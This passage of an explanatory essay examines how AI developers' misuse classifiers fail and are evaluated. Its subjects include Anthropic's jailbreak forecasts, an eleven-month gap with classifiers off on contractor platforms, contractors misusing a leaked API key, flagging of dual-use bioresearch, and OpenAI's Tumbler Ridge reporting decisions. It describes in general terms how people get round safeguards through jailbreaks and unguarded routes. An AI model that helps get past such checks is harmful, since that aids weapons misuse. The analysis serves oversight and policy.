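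That share depends on how often people publish new jailbreaks and how quickly the company repairs them. If a new one appears every *N* days, each repair takes *D* days, and the jailbreaks don't overlap, then

$$\text{share of days with a public jailbreak} = \frac{D}{N}$$

If a new jailbreak appeared every 50 days (an invented figure) and each took five to ten days to fix, a jailbreak would be available 10 to 20 percent of the time, which would match Anthropic's forecast. If each took 25 days to fix, one would be available half the time. Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

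Anthropic said in a footnote that it would treat an outage of the output classifiers as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, if the model answered harmful questions as a result. It expected such outages to be rare.

### The "very low" rating of February 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its main evidence was that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. The firms it hired to watch private forums and black markets had not found one either, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have gained access to the right ones.

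Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme and other outside testers had found jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped, and it did not say how long. Jailbreaks that stay private don't count against the forecast, but a slow fix would matter a great deal if somebody published the jailbreak.

By then the programme paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with $26,000 in May 2025, and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and use eight biology questions to attack a version of the model set aside for the purpose.

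Anthropic calculated that the old top reward paid $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find. On the same assumption, the new one pays $900 an hour. But the only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and at that pace the new reward pays $450 an hour, less than the $520 calculated for the old one.

There is also reason to doubt that the programme finds most of the jailbreaks that skilled attackers could find. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on the August report, concluded that Britain's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

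Anthropic's reduced emphasis on offline monitoring also weakens its evidence, because a company that looks less for successful attacks can conclude less from not having seen any.

### Whether an attacker needs weeks of help

If Anthropic is right that a non-expert would need help over weeks or months, a jailbreak that works for only a few days is of limited use.

If one session is enough, the 2025 forecast is much less reassuring, because the attacker can simply wait for a jailbreak to appear. Suppose that one is available on 10% of days and that the days are independent. The chance of at least one such day in a month is

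$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

In practice the days would cluster, since a jailbreak usually works until someone fixes the flaw. Clustering makes any given month less likely to include one of these days. But 10% of a year is more than 36 days, so a patient attacker would still get a session on one of them.

In Anthropic's own trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with a Claude model without safeguards scored 63% on average (±13 points), and those with only the internet scored 25%. Every plan still contained critical failures, which supports Anthropic's view that a novice would need to come back with more questions.

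The trial tested written plans, not laboratory work. It used Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had not repeated it with Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February.

Anthropic argued that its safeguards would still help if its assumption was wrong, because the classifiers also aim to block brief requests and because many jailbreaks make answers worse. The AI Security Institute's results cast doubt on the second reason.

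thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few steps, so a single conversation could make a large difference. This is most plausible for people with scientific training. A novice is likely to be stuck on many steps, including practical ones that a written answer can't teach.

### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, which collect people's judgments of a model's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

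About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing from these conversations reached a reviewer. To find a concerning conversation later, someone would have had to search the raw transcripts.

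Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for instance as a red teamer.

Anthropic was much more careful with the users it exempted deliberately. In November 2025, it began granting exemptions to individual employees instead of whole organisations. Even the 10,000 exemptions it granted for one life sciences company equalled a fifth of the number of contractors.

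The models kept any refusal training they had while the classifiers were off. But Anthropic had written in February that many public jailbreaks get around refusals on most models without classifiers. By the standard in its 2025 footnote, the outage was worse than a period with a public jailbreak if the models gave any harmful answers during it. Anthropic had forecast public jailbreaks on one day in five to ten, but the contractors' traffic went without blocking classifiers every day for eleven months.

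The Next Web describes another failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, with no biology classifiers blocking requests. The key could be used this way for several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken model weights or accessed customer data.

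### Why the existing checks missed the gap

As with the nuclear classifier, which screened only part of Claude's traffic, accuracy doesn't help with conversations that never reach the classifier. If *c* is the share of concerning conversations that pass through the classifier and *d* is its detection rate on those, the overall detection rate is

$$D_{\text{overall}} = c \times d$$

A classifier that detects 95% of the concerning conversations it screens catches 85.5% of all concerning conversations if a tenth of them take a route it doesn't cover. It catches none from an attacker who uses only that route.

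When classifiers are not running on a route, the relevant figure is that route's share of concerning conversations rather than its share of all traffic. A route that carries little of a company's traffic can carry most of the dangerous conversations if attackers know about it.

None of the performance figures Anthropic published during those months could have revealed the gap. The 0.05% flag rate from December 2025 could be correct for the traffic its researchers measured and still provide no information about the contractors. The bug bounty could not have exposed the gap either, because its participants attack a system with the classifiers running.

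By February 2026, Anthropic was regularly sending identical prompts to its models on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the classifiers blocked the same content everywhere. Running the same test on the feedback platforms would probably have revealed the gap at once. But Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

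### What the retrospective review could find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent through the platforms in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web's figures give this breakdown:

| Source of the transcripts | Rated high risk | Reported as read by staff |
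|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | No figure |
| Deliberate red teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All other use | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. The finding is good evidence about the 62 transcripts because people read every one.

The evidence on red teaming is weaker. A random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts showed no misuse, but at the 95% confidence level, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. Anthropic also named red teaming as work an attacker could use to gain access. Red teamers are supposed to send dangerous requests, so even a careful reader might not recognise one who wanted the answers.

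The review's detection rate is also uncertain. The model searched what people wrote, and some attacks look harmless unless read alongside the chatbot's answer. It was looking for biological content, so it could have missed conversations about chemical weapons. On the other hand, a review of old transcripts can use a newer model and more computation than live blocking allows, and contractors who never encountered a classifier had less reason to disguise their requests.

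Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument again depends on attackers needing prolonged help. Even if they do, a contractor could have gotten it through many short conversations.

### The corrected rating

In August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

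thezvi considers this the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance that they had found a route without any, and not a jailbreak.

The size of the correction is hard to judge, because "low" and "very low" have no strict definitions. Anthropic gave numbers for a different danger, an attack with a new kind of weapon by a well-resourced group. According to thezvi, the company put the chance that a given group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the group then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives

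$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{200{,}000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = \frac{1}{500}$$

The overall estimates that thezvi quotes run from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range, and thezvi thinks even the highest is too low. These estimates are ten times those for a single group, which would make sense if there were about ten such groups. The calculation as thezvi describes it has no term for how often classifiers fail, so outsiders can't use it to work out how much an eleven-month gap matters.

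Anthropic also changed its threshold for this danger between the two reports, from AI that could "significantly help" such a group to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. It may be right that the new wording describes the danger better, but the same conclusion in both reports is not evidence that the risk has stayed the same.

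### What providers publish and what they withhold

Providers publish some measures of their classifiers much more readily than others:

| Information | What is public |
|---|---|
| Flag rate on live traffic | Occasional figures, averaged over all users |
| Successful attacks in red teaming and bounty programmes | Counts for some systems |
| Detection rate on a company's own test set | Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic |
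| Precision on a test set | OpenAI's figures from 2025 |
| Precision on live traffic | No known figure |
| Missed conversations in live traffic | No known figure |
| Constitutions | Anthropic's 2025 version for chemical weapons |
| Thresholds of the classifiers in service | No known figure |

Anthropic also regularly publishes enforcement totals. From July to December 2025, it received about 52,000 appeals against bans and granted about 1,700 of them, or 3.3%. The totals aren't specific to weapons. They also leave out people whose requests a classifier blocked without a ban, so they are of little use for estimating the classifier's precision.

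Misses in live traffic are hard to measure. In the invented example of 10 million conversations, a classifier with a detection rate of 95% missed five concerning ones. A reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about two million to find one of them. A company can narrow the search with a stronger model, as Anthropic did for the contractors, but it finds only what that model can detect.

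Precision is much easier to measure, because reviewers need to read only flagged conversations. A random sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. Reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as concerning, and privacy rules might limit what they could read. A company could still publish an approximate figure and explain its method.

Companies have security reasons for withholding some of this. Anthropic said its 2025 report omitted proprietary information, unfinished analysis and material that could help attackers. In February 2026 the company removed the entire description of one safeguard, along with one of the eight ways it thought an attacker might get help, citing public safety.

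These reasons are strongest for thresholds and constitutions. An attacker who knew exactly what a classifier blocks could write requests that it would just barely allow. Anthropic published one constitution, but it was for a test system, not for the classifiers it runs now.

The case for withholding totals is weaker. Publishing a classifier's precision doesn't reveal how to get past it, though a very low figure might suggest that reviewers have too many false alarms to notice a real attack. Knowing how long a repair typically takes would help an attacker who already had a jailbreak. A company could limit that risk by publishing the repair time months later, or by giving it only to an outside reviewer.

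### Who checks the reports

Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version and other materials. In May, METR published a review of the February risk report's section on automated research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. METR reviewed both the text it first received and the changes Anthropic was expected to make.

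The sections on chemical and biological weapons did not get a published review of this kind. METR's later reviews of the August report also covered misalignment and automated research. A reviewer of the February weapons section might have asked which traffic the classifiers applied to, but could have found the gap only if Anthropic's answer had included the feedback platforms.

Anthropic gives American and British government testers ongoing access, and they look mainly for ways to bypass the classifiers. Their testing can show that a classifier is hard to bypass, but not that it is running everywhere.

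The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has sections on redactions and on how the company selects outside reviewers and gives them access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can now request an external review of a risk report. It did not request one for the August report, and thezvi recommends that it do so next time.

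Anthropic used one of its own models to review the August assessment of misalignment and gave it access to internal documents and messages. The Next Web reports that the review criticised the company for fully redacting an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. A review by the company's own model is not independent, but readers learned from it about a redaction whose importance they could not have judged themselves.

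According to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed the gap partly to encourage other developers to look for similar ones. Other companies may have no such gaps, may not have looked, or may have found some and not disclosed them. Ranking companies by their disclosed failures would penalise Anthropic for disclosing more than the others.

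### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, but it doesn't require companies to publish a classifier's detection rate, precision or flag rate.

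Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These are mainly incidents that cause actual harm, such as deaths after someone steals a model's weights, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A gap in classifier coverage with no known harm does not appear to qualify. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that overlooked a gap could therefore argue that its earlier assurances were lawful.

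New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims. It allows 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, covering the risks, the safeguards and any outside evaluation. They also agree to update a report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously undermined their case for the model's safety. This commitment suits a discovery like Anthropic's better than a rule that applies only after harm. But the full reports go to the regulator, and the public may see only summaries.

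Anthropic's risk reports go further than these laws in some respects, but the company doesn't present them as complete legal disclosures. It wrote in February that it addresses legal requirements, such as those in SB 53, in separate documents, and it lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In June 2026, two months before it disclosed the gap, Anthropic (2026) proposed stricter rules that would require developers of the most capable models to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, show how they had reduced those risks, and publish the results. A government agency would oversee the developers and have the power to act on what it learned. Such an agency could require a company to list every route to its models and prove that the classifiers run on each one, without making the constitution or thresholds public.

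## Telling a concerning user from a benign one

A regulator could check that classifiers run on every route to a model, but it would be much harder to check whether the users they flag are dangerous, because that depends on what those users intend to do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned their accounts but could not establish what the scientists wanted, and it wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

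### Five cases of working scientists

Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, because identifying them could expose them to harm.

| Type of work | Signals beyond the text of a request | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a virus | Link to a military research institute; a platform that hid its users' location and conversations | Blocked the requests |
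| Planning experiments on a virus | Hidden location; anonymous email account | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application for other virus research | Link to a state laboratory; an account that a reseller shared among customers | Let the work through |
| Cataloguing and improving toxins, with medicines as the stated goal | Blocked country; state support | Let most of the work through |
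| Redesigning toxins, mostly for stated medical uses | Blocked country; state support; deliberately vague progress reports | Let most of the work through |

In the first case, a classifier flag led investigators to the platform behind the request. In the second, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the weak models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and that a stronger model could have helped much more.

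The other three cases show how much a content classifier can let through. In one, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. Anthropic says it designed the classifier in the two toxin cases to keep novices from making known weapons, so research on new compounds fell outside its purpose. None of the five cases involved Fable 5, whose classifiers cover far more dual-use research.

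In the toxin cases, Anthropic said it issued the bans because the researchers had used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. A provider can enforce that rule without deciding whether anyone wants a weapon, so the bans can be correct under the rule even if the research was peaceful.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company did not say how many had that potential. The search covered only activity linked to particular institutions, so it can't show how common such research is among all users, and it could easily miss a dangerous person who works alone.

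### Signals outside the message

Anthropic argues that people who state a wish to cause harm are usually unsophisticated, because capable actors know that AI companies are watching. Its investigators therefore look for evidence that no single message contains, such as where the user is, who employs them and what else the account has done. All of this evidence also fits innocent people:

| Signal | Why it causes concern | Why an innocent user might show it |
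|---|---|---|
| Hidden location | The user may want to avoid scrutiny | Scientists in blocked countries have to hide their location to use Claude at all |
| Anonymous or newly created account | It is hard to connect to a person or an earlier ban | Many people value privacy, and a reseller may have created the account |
| Military or state institution | It may have a weapons programme | Armed forces study diseases that threaten their troops, and governments fund ordinary science |
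| Vague descriptions of the work | They may hide its purpose | Researchers may want to protect unpublished or commercially valuable results |
| A project spread over many sessions | No single request reveals the whole project | People normally do long projects in pieces |

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the cases are current public health threats somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious by itself. He said that evading access controls could reflect a desire for secrecy, which can indicate a weapons programme, or scientists' wish to use the best tools available. Another expert, who asked not to be named, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers bypassing a block to get the help their American and European colleagues already have.

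How much a signal should change an investigator's mind depends on how much more common it is among concerning users than among harmless ones:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{concerning})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Suppose that one in 10,000 scientists who use Claude from a blocked country works on weapons (an invented figure). All 10,000 have to hide their location, so hiding it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help identify the weapons scientist. If vague progress reports were three times as common among weapons scientists as among the others, a vague report would raise the chance that its writer works on weapons to about one in 3,300.

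Several signals together can be much stronger evidence than one if they have separate causes. Three independent signals, each twice as common among weapons scientists, would raise the chance to about one in 1,250. But a hidden location, an anonymous email address and a reseller's account may all result from living in a country where the chatbot is blocked. An investigator who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

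Resellers make patterns across an account harder to interpret. The reseller's account in the third case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so requests that look like parts of one project could come from different people. The threat report also describes AI companies that passed their users' requests to Claude without the users' knowledge. A person can therefore appear to be hiding their identity without having chosen to.

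Sometimes even the researchers don't know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Even a perfect assessment of those researchers' intent would have found nothing hostile.

### Why flags for intent have no known error rate

To calculate precision or a detection rate, someone has to decide whether each flag was right. A specialist can check a flag for restricted content by reading the text, but checking a flag for hostile intent requires knowing what the user wanted, which a provider can seldom find out.

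Suppose that a provider flags 1,000 of its ten million accounts as possibly belonging to people who want a weapon. Investigators establish that ten of the users did want one and that 200 did not. They never find out about the other 790. The precision of the flags could then be anything in this range:

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000} = 1\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10+790}{1{,}000} = 80\%$$

Intent is unknown in all five of Anthropic's cases, so the share of those users who meant harm could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Flagging more accounts wouldn't narrow this range if the same proportion of cases remained unresolved.

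The false-positive rate can't exceed about 0.01%, because the provider flagged at most 990 harmless users out of nearly ten million.

The detection rate has no useful limits, because nobody has investigated the accounts that the provider did not flag.

A user's later behaviour doesn't reliably show whether they were dangerous, because a ban can change that behaviour. A banned user who never attacks anyone may have been harmless all along, given up or moved to another service. In Anthropic's first case, the platform's operator regained access within days. A state weapons programme could also stay secret for decades.

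If a suspected user carries out an attack, the company will probably learn that its suspicion was correct, but it will rarely get comparable proof that a suspected user was harmless. A company that adjusts its threshold only in response to known attacks will therefore tend to lower it, without seeing most of the harm to innocent users.

Koblentz said that judging whether research belongs to a weapons programme would require evidence about the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and whether the country has an active programme. An AI company can look up some of this, but finding out whether a country has an active programme may require secret intelligence. A government that has such intelligence may be unable to share its answer with the company, let alone the public.

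Providers could have several reviewers judge the same cases independently to measure how consistent their judgments are, but all the reviewers could make the same mistake. Providers could also ask testers to act out a weapons project, as OpenAI in effect did in 2025 when it sent its red teamers' traffic to its enforcement team. They would know the testers' intent, but real attackers may behave very differently.

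### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

After flagging a user, a provider also has to decide whether to tell the authorities. OpenAI made that decision in June 2025 about a user who, on 10 February 2026, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack was a shooting, which CBRN classifiers are not designed to detect, but a company that flags a suspected weapon-maker faces the same choice.

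Detection worked on at least the attacker's first account. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's conversations several times, according to Owen and Hayes in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (CP24, 2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the account over possible violent intentions and banned it more than seven months before the attack. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it.

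In 2025, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI could report a user to police if a human reviewer judged that the person was an imminent threat to others. The company said the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account had not met its threshold, which *OpenAI vows safety policy changes after Tumbler Ridge shooting* quotes as "credible and imminent planning" of serious violence. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

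The threshold for reporting a user to the police was higher than for banning them because a mistaken report can do more harm. OpenAI said it tries to avoid over-enforcement partly because police arriving at someone's door can be distressing.

But when a company bans a user without reporting them, there can be nobody monitoring that person afterward. The attacker had a second account that got around OpenAI's system for keeping banned users out. According to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), the company found the account only after the RCMP had announced the attacker's name.

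The decision not to report looks like a terrible mistake in hindsight, but judging whether the threshold was too high would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had considered reporting and what their users did afterwards. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would have directed police to 999 people who weren't going to attack anyone for every one who was. That might still be worthwhile if the police could make careful inquiries without treating everyone as a suspect. It is also unknown whether a report would have prevented this attack.

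A threshold based on imminence suits biological weapons even less well, because someone could work on one for months or years before an attack was imminent. Police may also be the wrong authority, because if a government is paying for the research, its own police are unlikely to stop it. In its first case, Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies and with government authorities it did not name.

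### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 26 February, CP24 (2026) reported on a letter from OpenAI to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI wrote that it would have told police about the account if its new steps had been in place in 2025. It had already made some of the changes in the months before the letter, bringing in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess cases and making its criteria for contacting police more flexible. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic.

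In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). Days later the company explained its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), without mentioning Tumbler Ridge. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review it alongside earlier conversations and behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

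That wording is very close to the old threshold, but OpenAI applies it differently. Reviewers can now report someone who has not discussed all three of a target, a method and a time, because a person planning violence may never mention them all to a chatbot. This makes a miss like the one in 2025 less likely, but it gives reviewers more discretion and makes their decisions harder to predict.

OpenAI has also tried to make ChatGPT recognise danger that develops gradually, through updates described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). On 30 October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone appears fixated on violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI may pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several of its conversations this way, and it plans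 to give teenagers less practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether the new criteria have increased referrals since 2025. OpenAI also did not say how many referrals concerned a real danger, which it could learn only if police told it what they found.

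OpenAI plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027. Its *Trust & transparency* page already lists the number of requests the company receives, including 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic acted against the scientists because missing a weapons project could have severe consequences, according to Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, in Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," he said, but he found it concerning that a military institution was doing this kind of virus research.

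Two former US officials who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication supported this view. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warned that hostile groups could use research that looks legitimate to create new pathogens. Requiring proof would then give the most protection to the most careful attackers. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, wants companies to limit the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers. He argues that scientists in Russia, China and North Korea should not have these models because those countries are still developing biological weapons.

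Weber also called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, which goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Koblentz considers it a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. Even if Weber's claim is wrong, a small chance of catastrophic misuse can justify refusing help, which is also the argument for Fable 5's broad blocking.

But this depends on the refusal achieving something. The platform in the first case came back after the bans, and its operator arranged to send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. The second case is more encouraging because the researcher got only limited help from weaker models. As weaker and less protected models improve, one company's bans will accomplish less.

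### Legitimate science and privacy

The scientists may instead have been developing vaccines, medicines or ways to recognise a natural outbreak early. If so, Anthropic slowed useful work. Scientists in this position are held back because of where they live or who employs them, even if another scientist could send an identical request without trouble.

Being suspected can also harm a person more than losing access to a chatbot. Anthropic protects the scientists from the public by not publishing their names, but it may still share information with governments. People can't correct a report they don't know about. OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, but reopening an account doesn't undo a police investigation.

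Looking for patterns across an account also raises a privacy objection, because the provider has to keep and connect conversations that are mostly harmless. People tell chatbots about illnesses, family conflicts and violent thoughts that they will never act on. They may stop if they believe the company could pass their words to the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement.

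Anthropic replies that it can't identify misuse without retaining some data and knowing something about users and their institutions. In the first case, a service that kept no records had helped hide what the researchers were doing. More context can also clear innocent users. When Anthropic reviewed flagged nuclear conversations together, it recognised that they were about the news. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to users' information and work under confidentiality rules.

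These replies are more convincing when the user is a frightened teenager or a novelist than when the user is a professional scientist. Earlier messages may show that a violent passage belongs to a novel, but they are much less likely to show what a laboratory will do with its results. Verification programmes are another way to get that evidence, because the user provides it openly, but they don't help a scientist whose country the company doesn't serve.

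A provider can reduce the harm of its mistakes by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. Weak signals might justify a more cautious answer, which does little harm to an innocent user. A ban should require stronger evidence, and a report to the authorities should require even stronger evidence. This doesn't make the flags more accurate or resolve the difficult cases in which the signals are weak but the possible harm is enormous.

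### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic chose which cases to publish and which details to leave out. It also benefits if people believe that its models are powerful and its safeguards catch misuse. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public that fall and that one of its researchers had resigned over safety two days earlier. These are reasons to want someone outside the company to check the cases, though they are not evidence that the cases are false or exaggerated.

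Some of the coverage soon left out Anthropic's statement that it could not determine intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described scientists using them "to create potential biological weapons". Readers of those articles could easily conclude that Anthropic had established the researchers' intent.

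In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed several unflattering facts. Its classifiers let much of the work through, a banned operator returned within days, and most of the 35 research efforts looked ordinary. Weber and Monarez also reviewed the findings, but there is no public sign that they examined the underlying conversations and account records.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the attempts but objected that these efforts were voluntary. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects to companies making such "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A government could set the rules instead, but it would have its own reasons to watch people, and its secret decisions could be just as hard to check.

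OpenAI's account of Tumbler Ridge is also hard to verify. British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the company had gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents.

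OpenAI may have sound legal or privacy reasons to resist, and it has given police information about the attacker's accounts. But without the conversations, outsiders can't judge whether the 2025 decision was reasonable under the old threshold, or whether the new threshold would have led to a report.

Independent experts could check OpenAI's decisions without making the conversations public. After the attack, Canada's government and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify police, according to CIPPIC. These experts could also review a random sample of the cases OpenAI decided not to report, under the same confidentiality rules as its staff. They still wouldn't know what most of the users intended, but they could publish how often they disagreed with OpenAI.
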